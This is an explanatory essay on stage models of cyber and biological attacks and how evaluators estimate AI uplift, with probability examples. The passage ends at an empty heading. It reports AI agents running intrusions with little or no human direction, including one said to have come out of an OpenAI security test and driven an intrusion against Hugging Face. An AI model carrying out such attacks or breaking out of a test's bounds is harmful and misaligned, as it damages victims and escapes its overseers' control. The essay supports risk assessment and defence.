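# Stage models of catastrophic attacks and where AI help enters them

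## What is a stage model of an attack, and what can it show about AI?

A stage model of an attack is a list or graph of the steps an attack must go through, from the decision to do harm to the harm itself. Armed forces, computer security teams and biosecurity analysts all make these models, mostly to find where a defender can best step in. Companies that develop AI, and the government bodies that test it, now use the same models to judge how much an AI system would help someone attempting a serious attack.

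Suppose a gang wants to lock a company's files and demand money for their return. The gang is the *actor*, which could also be a single person or a state. Its *pathway* is the complete route from that intention to the locked files. Bribing an employee to do the same damage would be a different pathway. A *stage* is a part of the pathway with its own goal, such as gaining initial access to the company's network, which the gang must meet before the next part can succeed. Analysts call a stage model a *kill chain* when its stages come in a fixed order.

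*State* is whatever the gang has learned, gained or built so far and needs for the next step, such as its notes on how the company's network fits together. A *handoff* is the point where the result of one stage becomes the starting material of the next, as when the member who wrote the file-locking program gives it to the member who has the foothold. A handoff can fail even if it looks trivial on a diagram, for example because the program doesn't run on the company's machines.

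*Uplift* is the gain in success, speed or scale that an actor gets from AI, compared with working without it. If the gang used to need a week and a hired translator to write a believable letter in the company's language, and with AI needs only an hour, the time and the fee saved are uplift. A *bounded contribution* is AI work done in one short episode that leaves a usable result, while the AI itself carries nothing over. Writing the letter is one example. *Sustained effort* is work over many steps or a long time in which a person or an AI keeps track of progress, recovers from failures and adapts, such as staying inside the network for three weeks while the company's staff keep changing things.

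### The military chain and the broken link

The best-known military chain has six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It grew out of an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff of the United States Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. Finding is discovering a possible target, fixing is determining its position accurately, tracking is following it as it moves, and targeting is choosing a suitable means of acting on it. Engaging is taking that action, which General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, noted could as easily be delivering rations to refugees as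 dropping a bomb. Assessing is finding out what the action achieved.

Jumper worried about the connections between the stages. He thought the Air Force already had most of the tools, and that the remaining work was to connect its sensors, judge their output automatically and shorten the steps before action. He also thought the service had put too much emphasis on gathering pictures. "No target ever died in the collection process," he said. Even an excellent result at one stage, such as a superb photograph, doesn't affect the outcome if it reaches no pilot in time.

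The targets understood this too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain*, Serb forces hid their tanks under trees when not in action, and al Qaeda and Taliban fighters hid in caves. They had no defense against a guided bomb, but they did not need one as long as nobody could find them.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They explain that the military speaks of a "chain" because any one deficiency interrupts the whole process, and they propose a seven-stage chain for computer intrusions. Because the intruder has to get through every stage, the defender needs only one countermeasure that works. They conclude that, contrary to conventional wisdom, a persistent intruder has no inherent advantage. They illustrate this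 with three attempts by the same intruders over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, then discovered that the attempt relied on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, against which they had no protection. In March the intruders used the same flaw but changed the packaging and the delivery, which got them past the defences that had worked before. By June the defenders had countermeasures at most stages. Each time, at least one countermeasure was in place and was enough to stop the intrusion. The paper concludes that even a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) does not help an intruder who reuses tools that the defenders already recognise.

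The reasoning also applies to attacks that don't involve computers. Hutchins and colleagues mention an earlier chain for roadside bombs, which runs from the attackers' funding to the explosion, and a seven-step model of terrorist planning that the United States Army uses. The reasoning assumes that the attacker has no way around the broken link. It also assumes that stopping one attempt is worth something even if the attacker comes back, as the intruders whom the Lockheed Martin analysts had in mind did repeatedly.

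### Turning the argument round

An evaluator of AI starts from the same chain and asks which link the AI makes easier and whether the actor can manage the others.

If every stage of an attack is necessary, failure at any one of them stops it, so AI help with a single stage may not be enough to complete it. How much that help raises the chance of the whole attack depends on the attacker's chances at the other stages. Suppose two groups both lack the skill to write a piece of software they need. The first has money, experienced operators and a way into its target, so an AI that writes the software gives it a working plan. The second has little beyond the wish to do harm, so the same software leaves it stalled at the next stage.

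Analysts look for the *bottleneck*, the stage that most limits the whole attack because it is unlikely to succeed or requires a lot of resources. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a sharp drop in the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to demand a lot of them. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. They also distinguish *capability uplift*, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, which lets attackers work faster and against more targets. An attacker who could already complete every stage gains no new ability from AI, but may be able to attack a hundred victims instead of one.

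The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly advises its members to map how an attack would proceed, identify the stages at which AI help would be necessary or a large advantage, and concentrate their safeguards on keeping the barriers at those stages high.

### One piece of work, or the whole attack

In May 2026 Google described a criminal group that had planned to use a working zero-day exploit against many targets at once. Google believes the group developed the exploit with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors in using the exploit probably interfered with the plan, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the company's discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack. People chose the aim, planned the campaign and had to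 carry it out, while the AI supplied one component. That component was of a difficult kind that used to keep most criminals out, but the plan still seems to have failed in the parts that people did themselves. Less dramatic uses are far more common. Rodriguez and colleagues list people asking AI to look up background on an organisation, make fraudulent business emails more persuasive, or pick out the sensitive documents in a large store of files. In each case the AI answers the request and the person carries out the rest of the work.

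In November 2026 Google reported an attack by a system its analysts named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system's linked AI agents watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out what each fix had repaired, and attacked through the flaw. No person reviewed the results or chose the next step at any stage, so the system had to track its own progress and pass results from one stage to the next. People were still behind the attack. They built the system, and the data on their server pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. How far the attack got is less certain than the headline suggests. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google drew its findings from a server that the hackers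 had left exposed, where it also found scripts that could support further work inside a victim's network. Those scripts are weaker evidence for that later stage than a record of it succeeding would be.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, which develops the Claude models, detected that September. The Decoder reported that the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign and stepped in only at a few critical decisions; most of the attacks failed and a small number succeeded. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted scepticism among security experts. Even if the percentage is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because it measures a share of the effort, and the remaining 10 to 20 percent may include the decisions on which the rest of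 the attack depends.

Whether Google's November case deserves its "first" depends on what one counts as an attacker and as a whole attack. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. By July there were two possible examples. The security firm Sysdig claimed to have documented a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran alone (The News International, *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack*, 2026). Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, said that an autonomous agent system had driven an intrusion into its own infrastructure "end-to-end". According to Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, that agent came out of a security test at OpenAI, so there was no human attacker. Attacks are clearly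 becoming more autonomous. In October the security company Symantec published the captured instructions of an agent built to do everything from scanning for targets to reinfecting them. "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work," its researchers told Infosecurity Magazine (*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, 2026), although the decoy system that caught the agent never ran its tools.

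AI companies' safety rules reflect the same contrast. The Frontier Model Forum finds that their cyber thresholds typically come in two versions. One covers a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers a system that can execute an attack end to end without human intervention. These require different abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that long autonomous attacks had mostly failed because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the operational state and could not recover from simple errors without human help. Someone who wants one piece of code or one letter can notice such a mistake and ask again, but in a long attack with nobody watching, a single mistake can end the attack.

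So for each stage of a cyber or biological attack, the question is whether a short, bounded piece of AI work can complete it. If the stage still needs sustained effort, the next question is whether people or AI can supply that effort.

### Why a score on one task leaves the question open

Most published tests of AI in this area give a model a single prepared problem. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Someone has already chosen the target, made sure it has a weakness and set up the access, so the test leaves out the handoffs from the previous stage and to the next one.

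The British government's AI Security Institute has tested one model on both separate challenges and a full chain of attack steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded at expert-level challenges 73 percent of the time. The institute also ran it on a cyber range, an isolated practice network, where an attack has 32 linked steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. The two results come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure how much harder it is to link steps together. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts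 a month later. The April test conditions favored the model in some respects, since the testers directed it and gave it network access, and the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The pattern holds more widely. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which compares 19 benchmarks of AI-run security testing, concludes that competence on individual steps does not necessarily add up to success over the full chain. On the benchmarks closest to real engagements, with many machines and defensive controls, success rates stay below 10 percent. The survey also shows how much a score owes to the test. The average of the best reported results fell from 30 percent in 2023 to under 15 percent in 2025 and 2026, years in which models improved a great deal, while the harder full-scope tests became more common. (The 2023 figure rests on one benchmark.)

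Benchmark scores also cluster on a few stages of an attack. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks, it found that they mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. A model's score on the combined index can therefore rise steeply while its ability at other stages goes unmeasured. Rodriguez and colleagues name several stages that evaluators had neglected, including reconnaissance and evading detection. A high score also does not reliably predict success on harder work of the same type. Bengio and colleagues cite a system that placed in the top 3 percent of a high-school-level competition but solved nothing in a professional one.

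Testing a model alone also leaves out the person using it, which can make the result misleading. A high score on one task may overstate the danger if the people likely to use the model could not manage the remaining stages. Failure on the 32-step range may understate it. An agent that stalls at step 22 has failed as an autonomous attacker, but a competent person could use its notes and access to continue the attack. How much those 22 steps would help depends on the person, whom the range does not test.

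## How are cyber and biological attacks divided into stages?

Analysts decide where one step of an attack ends and the next begins, so a result such as an AI agent finishing 22 of 32 steps depends on their choices. If another analyst divided the same attack into seven or eighteen parts, the same actions would complete a different share of it. A claim that AI can do "half of an attack" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scheme it is based on. Analysts also divide attacks for different purposes. Lockheed Martin's team wanted to catch intruders early, while the biosecurity researchers behind one of the newest schemes wanted questions to put to AI models.

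### Seven phases of an intrusion

Hutchins and two colleagues wrote their 2011 paper for organisations facing advanced persistent threats, which are trained, well-funded groups that attack repeatedly over years to steal commercial or military secrets. Such a group has to build something that can cross a boundary its victim trusts, establish a presence on the other side, and act from there. The three analysts split this work into seven phases, always in the same order.

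In the first phase, *reconnaissance*, the intruder chooses a target and learns about it, often from public material such as conference proceedings and mailing lists. In *weaponization*, the intruder combines an exploit with a program that gives remote control of a machine, typically using an automated tool, and often hides both in an ordinary-looking document. In *delivery*, the intruder gets this package to the victim. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident team mostly saw these groups use email attachments, websites and USB sticks.

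*Exploitation* starts when the intruder's code runs on the victim's machine. A software flaw or an automatic feature of the operating system may let it run, or the intruder may trick a person into starting it. During *installation*, the intruder sets up a lasting way back in. During *command and control*, the machine contacts a server run by the intruder, who can then send the machine instructions. The intruder carries out the purpose of the attack only in the seventh phase, *actions on objectives*. The gang that wants a ransom would lock the company's files at this point, and a spy would collect documents and copy them out. Some intruders only want to use the machine as a base for reaching others.

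The phases need very different amounts of work. Sending an email takes a moment, while searching a large network for the right documents can take weeks. Hutchins and colleagues note that the malware these groups use depends heavily on manual interaction, and that command and control gives the intruders "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. People did that work in 2011, but AI agents did it in the exploit_agent attack.

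Because the order is fixed, an alarm at the installation phase means that delivery and exploitation have already worked, and the analyst can go back and find out how. Hutchins and colleagues criticize ordinary incident response for beginning only after exploitation, which made it look as if defenders must always arrive too late. They set the seven phases against six things a defender can do to an attack (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) and look for gaps in the resulting grid. For example, an alert employee may notice a suspicious message at delivery, and a software update may already have closed the flaw needed for exploitation. Investigators have also used the chain to study past attacks. In March 2014 a United States Senate committee published a phase-by-phase analysis of the 2013 data breach at the retailer Target, which found several points at which the company's controls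 had failed to stop or notice the intruders.

### What the chain leaves out

Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, argued that the model can harm network security because it reinforces the old idea that defence means keeping malicious software outside the perimeter. The model's structure supports his argument, since six of its seven phases cover preparing to get in, getting in and gaining control. An intruder who then spends three months stealing passwords, moving between machines and looking for valuable data is in phase seven the whole time.

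Other critics point to attackers who skip phases. Microsoft describes the chain as linear and notes that attackers do not always go through every stage in sequence, as it expects. An intruder who has bought a working password can log in without building, delivering or installing a malicious program. Malone (2016), in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, quoted the insider-threat specialist Patrick Reidy, who found the chain excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". For example, the bribed employee in the earlier ransom example already works in the building and has permission to open the files.

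Hutchins and colleagues mention moving sideways between machines under the seventh phase, but they give the work inside the network little room because they wanted defenders to act sooner. They criticise an earlier model by the security company Mandiant partly because it starts from what intruders do after breaking in. The imbalance suits their purpose, but it can mislead someone who uses the chain to measure AI. An agent that completed the first six of the seven phases and then moved around the network without achieving anything would seem to have done 86 percent of an attack.

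### ATT&CK: goals without an order

The most widely used alternative is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), a catalogue of what attackers do from MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation in the United States. MITRE started it in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network. Lockheed Martin's chain compresses that part of an attack into its last phase.

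MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the layers of the catalogue. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal, such as getting account names and passwords. A *technique* is a way of achieving that goal, and a *sub-technique* is a narrower version of a technique. A *procedure* is the specific way an attacker has carried out a technique or sub-technique. MITRE's staff take most of this information from published reports of real incidents, and add some techniques from public research when they resemble what attackers already do.

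The October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives the current count for business networks as 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Phones and industrial control systems have separate catalogues with 12 tactics each. MITRE describes every tactic as something the adversary "is trying to" do. Reconnaissance and Resource Development come before any contact with the victim's network, and Initial Access is getting into it. Nine more tactics apply mainly once the intruder is inside: running code (Execution), keeping access (Persistence), gaining more permissions (Privilege Escalation), passing for normal activity (Stealth), breaking security tools (Defense Impairment), stealing passwords (Credential Access), learning how the network is laid out (Discovery), moving through it (Lateral Movement) and communicating with compromised machines (Command and Control). The remaining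 three are gathering data (Collection), stealing it (Exfiltration), and disrupting or destroying systems (Impact).

The number of tactics is partly an editorial choice. MITRE listed 14 in October 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). In April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the total to 15 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An AI system that could do everything under Defense Evasion would then have covered two tactics instead of one, with no change in its abilities.

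According to MITRE, the main difference between the two models is that the Lockheed Martin chain has ordered phases, while ATT&CK's tactics have no order. An attacker's goals change during an intrusion, so the tactics need not follow a sequence or all occur. An intruder who reaches a new machine may need to go back to Discovery, find that the account lacks the necessary permissions, return to Credential Access, and move on again. An attacker who has bought a password can go straight to Initial Access without making a malicious document.

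This makes it harder to judge whether an attacker, or an AI, could get through a whole attack. Two intrusions that use the same dozen techniques in a different order can look identical in the catalogue, and a list of the techniques an AI can perform doesn't show whether it can use the result of one in the next. MITRE regards the two models as complementary, with ATT&CK the more detailed. *Adversary Models*, a Portland State University course page, teaches students to use the kill chain to describe the course of an intrusion and ATT&CK to label each technique they observe in it.

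Because ATT&CK relies on published reports, it also lags behind new attacker methods and misses those nobody has noticed. The October edition added AI-related techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems, but only after someone had detected and described them.

### The Unified Kill Chain

Paul Pols combined the two approaches in his 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, written in collaboration with the security company Fox-IT. Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. His Unified Kill Chain has 18 phases, which come in an order, as in Lockheed Martin's model. A later white paper, *The Unified Kill Chain*, repeats the criticism that Lockheed Martin's 2011 chain concentrates on the perimeter and on malware, and presents Pols's chain as a model of entire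 attacks, by ransomware groups as well as spies.

*The Unified Kill Chain*, from the technical book publisher Packt, groups the 18 phases into three larger stages: initial foothold, network propagation and action on objectives. The important addition is network propagation, which covers spreading from the first machine to the rest of the network and includes much of what ATT&CK calls Discovery, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. The agent that broke in and then explored to no effect would have completed six of Lockheed Martin's seven phases, but only one of these three stages.

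Pols answers the criticism about malware more completely than the one about order. Putting the phases in sequence lets an analyst compare two attacks side by side, which an unordered list does not. But an intruder may have to repeat the middle stage for each part of the network, and a list of 18 phases read from top to bottom shows that stage only once. This repetition matters in judging AI, because an agent that succeeds at a phase the first time may, by the tenth, lose track of what it has learned.

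### Attack trees

Chains and catalogues start from what attackers have usually done, while Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, starts from a goal and maps the ways someone could reach it. The goal is the root of a tree, and the ways of achieving it are the branches. In his first example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These alternatives form an OR node, meaning that any one of them is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

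The analyst then gives each of the outermost branches a value, such as "possible" or "impossible" or an amount of money, and works back towards the root. If the value is cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person better, so that a bribe cost $80,000, the cost of the attack would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would hire thugs to make threats instead.

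The same calculation applies to help for the attacker as well as to obstacles. If AI cut the cost of one way into the safe from $100,000 to $70,000, a thief who could still bribe somebody for $20,000 would have no use for that help. Schneier found something similar with PGP, a program for encrypting email. People argued about how long its encryption keys should be, though an attacker could more easily record what the user typed or read the message off the screen. An AI that was very good at breaking codes would have been little help to most people trying to read PGP mail.

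Schneier advises combining the attack tree with knowledge of the attacker's skill, money and willingness to take risks. Bored graduate students won't usually bribe or blackmail anybody, for example, while organised criminals may risk prison.

Lockheed Martin's chain, drawn as a tree, is one AND node with seven branches. It contains no alternatives, although the analysts who use it know that intruders vary their methods. An AND node in one of Schneier's trees shows that the thief needs both things, but not which must come first or what the thief has to carry over from one to the other. A tree also can contain only the routes that somebody has thought of. Schneier recommends giving it to another person to extend, over several months if necessary, and concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

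### From a plan to a physical thing

In a 2024 study, OpenAI tested whether access to its GPT-4 model helped people with tasks relevant to creating a biological threat. It divided the process into five stages: *ideation* (forming the plan), *acquisition* (obtaining what the plan calls for), *magnification* (producing a larger quantity), *formulation* (turning the product into a form suited to release) and *release* (the attack itself). Participants wrote answers to a task for each stage, so the study could not show whether they would manage steps such as magnification in a laboratory.

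*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the same distinction its main division, separating planning and design from physical execution. Planning and design runs from the first idea to a detailed protocol, and may include designing or altering the organism itself. Physical execution runs from acquiring materials through laboratory handling and, for an attacker, weaponization, to release and possible spread. The point at which a design on a computer becomes a physical object is often called the *digital-to-physical transition* in discussions of AI and biosecurity.

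The transition is useful because current chatbots mostly help with planning. They can explain a concept or draft a plan, but an actor who has the plan still needs materials, equipment and somebody able to do the work. Much of the planning was also possible before chatbots. Batalis points to laboratory guides, teaching videos and scientific papers, which describe their methods so that other people can repeat them.

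Most of OpenAI's stages include both planning and physical work, the two categories Batalis distinguishes. A person can plan the release on paper before acquiring anything, and acquisition itself involves both desk work and physical work. It may therefore be better to treat the two schemes as a grid, with OpenAI's stages along one side and planning and physical work along the other. OpenAI's study filled in the planning row.

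Batalis warns that her diagram shows a straight path only for simplicity. In practice, steps may repeat, go backwards or come in a different order, and researchers often have to troubleshoot an experiment and revise their methods or materials. A failed experiment can therefore send someone from the lab back to digital planning, and a plan that looked finished may need much more work. A person or an AI can do that work only if somebody notices what went wrong and reports it accurately.

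Her report also describes two paths, one for an attacker and one for a legitimate scientist whose work leads to an accidental release. The paths share many steps because the science is the same whatever the intent, so a model builder cannot assume that a question about one of these steps is a sign of an attack.

### The Bacterial Biothreat Schema

The most detailed biological scheme comes from two consulting firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, which designed it to produce test questions for AI models. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) begin *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* with what they think is wrong with earlier tests.

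They object that a long list of separate questions fails to capture the parts of an attack and the links between them. If a model gets 75 percent of the questions wrong, but the 25 percent it gets right amount to fairly complete instructions for one task, the low score understates the danger. They also compare two models on 100 questions, divided into ten groups that each measure a different aspect of risk. One model answers four questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. The other answers everything correctly in five groups and nothing in the rest, for a total of 50. The second model scores higher but may have answered nothing correctly on the aspects that matter most, such as potential damage. The paper does not settle which model is more dangerous, and a reader can't tell from the totals.

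Ackerman and colleagues also criticise earlier benchmarks for not distinguishing between attackers. One such benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity. A state programme starts with trained scientists and would ask about advanced techniques, while a small group of extremists would need help with the basics. The researchers consider unskilled actors more likely to attempt an attack, and expect them to gain more from a model because they know so little. Those actors' questions may look exactly like an innocent beginner's, which makes it harder to write a realistic test or design a filter.

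They also complain that much of an attack isn't biological. An attacker has to choose a target, keep the plan secret and perhaps manipulate public reactions, and these operational matters affect the technical ones. For example, different ways of producing an agent need different precautions against discovery. They also include the decision to attack at all. Someone with a capable AI model may feel more confident of success, justifiably or not, and so be more willing to try. A test of technical knowledge alone would miss that effect.

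A five-level hierarchy links every test question to the part of the attack it concerns.

| Level | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Broad areas of activity in an attack | 9 |
| Elements | Parts of a category | 27 |
| Tasks | Specific activities that contribute to an element | 117 |
| Queries | Questions an attacker might ask in order to complete a task | 1,361, cut from 2,991 |
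| Prompts | The exact wording given to an AI model | Left to later papers |

The nine categories are Bioweapon Determination (deciding to use a bioweapon), Target Selection, Agent Determination, Acquisition, Production, Weaponization, Delivery and Execution, Attack Enhancement, and OPSEC (operational security, which here means avoiding discovery). Acquisition has the most tasks, with 24. Production has 20, and Attack Enhancement has five.

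Ten biosecurity specialists reviewed a first draft of the categories and elements and then proposed the tasks. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful and guessed how much a language model could contribute to it, a rating the researchers call "hardly a definitive judgment". Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote the queries. The researchers recruited the non-specialists to imitate untrained attackers. At least three people worked on each task, and at least five where the specialists thought AI might help a lot.

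The team then cut more than half of the queries. It removed those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside others because they concerned terrorism in general. The specialists had also been told to concentrate on tasks specific to biological weapons. This focus conflicts somewhat with the complaint that other benchmarks neglect the operational side. An attacker needs a way to communicate in secret whether or not the weapon is biological, and an AI that helped with this would provide real uplift that the schema leaves to a different benchmark. Even so, Bioweapon Determination, Target Selection, Attack Enhancement and OPSEC account for 40 of the 117 tasks, about a third. This share only roughly measures the non-biological part, because target selection may depend on biological knowledge and the other categories also contain operational tasks.

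Ackerman and colleagues measure uplift against ordinary search tools, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides little uplift by their measure, unless it finds the information much faster. This comparison is narrower than the usual one, because an actor without AI might also rely on a textbook, a colleague or patient work.

The researchers chose the word "schema" over "chain" after the specialists' review made clear that the process was often not linear, with feedback loops and several alternative routes. The schema's categories follow a rough order, as in a cyber kill chain, but some tasks apply only to certain routes, a little like the branches of an attack tree. It covers only bacteria so far, and leaves out AI that designs proteins or runs automated laboratories. As far as the researchers know, nobody who worked on it has planned or carried out a biological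 attack, so the tasks come from past cases and reasoning, and a determined attacker might find a route the schema doesn't list.

The researchers argue that other people can criticise the architecture because it is explicit. But they restrict the ordered list of tasks to vetted users, since it could serve as a blueprint, and publish only the names of the last four categories. That seems the right choice for safety, though it means most readers can judge only the scheme's upper levels.

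### Four headings for all of them

One can compare these schemes by sorting their parts under four headings. *Acquisition* is gathering the information, materials and other resources an attack needs. *Development* is making them into something usable. *Delivery* is getting the result to, or into, the target, and *execution* is the action that causes the harm.

| Scheme | Acquisition | Development | Delivery | Execution | What fits badly |
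|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion kill chain | Reconnaissance | Weaponization | Delivery, exploitation, installation | Actions on objectives | Command and control |
| ATT&CK | Reconnaissance, part of Resource Development | Part of Resource Development | Initial Access | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | The nine other tactics |
| Unified Kill Chain | Early part of initial foothold | Early part of initial foothold | Rest of initial foothold | Action on objectives | Network propagation |
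| OpenAI's five stages | Acquisition | Magnification, formulation | Release | Release | Ideation |
| CSET's two phases | Information-gathering, acquiring materials | Design, physical handling | Release and exposure | Release and exposure, possible spread | Ideation; the planning-to-physical line |
| Bacterial Biothreat Schema | Acquisition | Production, Weaponization | Delivery and Execution | Delivery and Execution | Bioweapon Determination, Target Selection, Agent Determination, Attack Enhancement, OPSEC |

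The table has no row for attack trees because they have no fixed stages. An analyst could label a branch with any of the four headings, or with none.

Some terms have more than one meaning. In ATT&CK, Execution means running malicious code, which may happen long before any harm, so it belongs among the nine tactics in the last column rather than under the heading "Execution". Weaponization means packaging software in one row and preparing a biological agent for use in another, so a reader who sees that AI "helps with weaponization" needs to know which meaning applies.

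Decisions about whether to attack, and whom, fall outside all four headings because they come before the actor starts acquiring anything. OpenAI and Batalis put them under ideation, and Ackerman and colleagues use up to three categories for them. Leaving these decisions out would hide any effect that AI has on an actor's willingness to attack.

Avoiding discovery and keeping control of machines fit badly into stages for a different reason. An intruder has to do both throughout the attack, and Ackerman and colleagues say explicitly that operational security (OPSEC) spans all stages. A table with four columns makes this work look marginal, though a long attack may depend on it more than on anything else.

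The nine ATT&CK tactics in the last column show how differently cyber and biological attacks are arranged. In a cyber attack, most of the attacker's work may come after delivery, as the intruder explores the network, gains permissions and reacts to the defenders. In the biological schemes, nearly all of the work comes before delivery, and delivery and execution share a heading because the release can cause harm without further action by the attacker. If an AI gets as far as delivery, a biological attack is therefore near its end, while a cyber attack may have barely started.

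## How much does help at one stage raise the chance of the whole attack?

In this example, the ransom gang's attack has one stage under each of the four headings, and the probabilities are imaginary. The gang has a 0.5 chance of acquiring what it needs, including a picture of the company's network. If it manages that, it has a 0.1 chance of developing a file-locking program that works there. With the program in hand, it has a 0.4 chance of delivering it into the network. Once the program is inside, the gang has a 0.5 chance of locking enough files to make the company pay.

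Now picture 1,000 gangs in the same position. About 500 get through acquisition. A tenth of those, 50, end up with a working program. Twenty of the 50 get it into the network, and 10 of the 20 get paid. Ten out of 1,000 is 0.01, which is also the result of multiplying the four chances:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01

Each figure is a *conditional success probability*, the chance that a stage succeeds given that all earlier stages have succeeded. In the usual notation, P(B | A) means the chance of B given that A has happened, and the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying that once for each further stage gives the product for an attack with stages S1 to S4:

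P(attack) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2 and S3)

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this product to cyber and biological attacks to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set. They stress that the product is exact, because it is the chain rule of probability. The stages don't have to be independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence. The main difficulty is estimating those probabilities accurately.

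### The ceiling set by the hardest stage

Multiplying one stage's chance by some factor multiplies the whole by the same factor, as long as the other stages stay as they were. For the gang, different kinds of AI help would work out like this:

| What the AI does | Chance of the whole attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | |
| Makes acquisition certain | 0.02 | 2 times |
| Raises development from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 times |
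| Makes development certain | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Makes every stage except development certain | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Raises every stage by half | 0.051 | 5 times |

Perfect help with acquisition only doubles the gang's chance, because the gang already succeeds at that stage half the time. Imperfect help with development, raising the chance there from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplies the overall chance by five. In general, raising a stage's chance from p to 1 multiplies the chance of the whole attack by 1/p. The whole attack can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage, so an AI that handled acquisition, delivery and execution flawlessly would still leave the gang with a 0.1 chance.

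This ceiling is the main reason for thinking that AI help with planning a biological attack might matter less than it seems to. Anterola and colleagues point out that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may barely raise the chance of the whole attack while other stages stay very unlikely. Those stages depend on physical resources or on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by practice and written instructions don't fully convey. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) reaches a similar view with a six-step chain. It rates success as already likely at the first three steps (forming the intent, forming the idea and obtaining the biological data) and as unlikely at making and testing the organism. Its ratings are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a change from "low" to "medium" at a late step deserves more attention than any change at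 an early one.

The hardest stage limits the chance of the whole attack only while it stays hard. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from this limit "a monitored, time-limited assumption", because design tools and laboratory automation may turn some physical barriers into information problems that AI can help with.

The last row of the table also shows that watching only the bottleneck can miss a large increase in risk. No stage in that row improves dramatically, and development still fails 85 percent of the time, but the gang's overall chance of success rises as much as it did when only development improved, from 0.1 to 0.5.

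These calculations are right only if help at one stage leaves the chances at the others unchanged, and it may not. Suppose the gang raises its chance at development to 0.5 by having an AI write the program, but nobody in the gang understands the code. When the program misbehaves inside the company's network, they can't repair it, so the chance at execution falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The whole attack then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the AI's help has doubled the gang's chance instead of multiplying it by five. The chance at execution could also rise, if the AI writes a more reliable program than the gang could have written. In both cases, the figure for execution should be the chance of succeeding with the program the gang actually has.

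### Other routes and repeated tries

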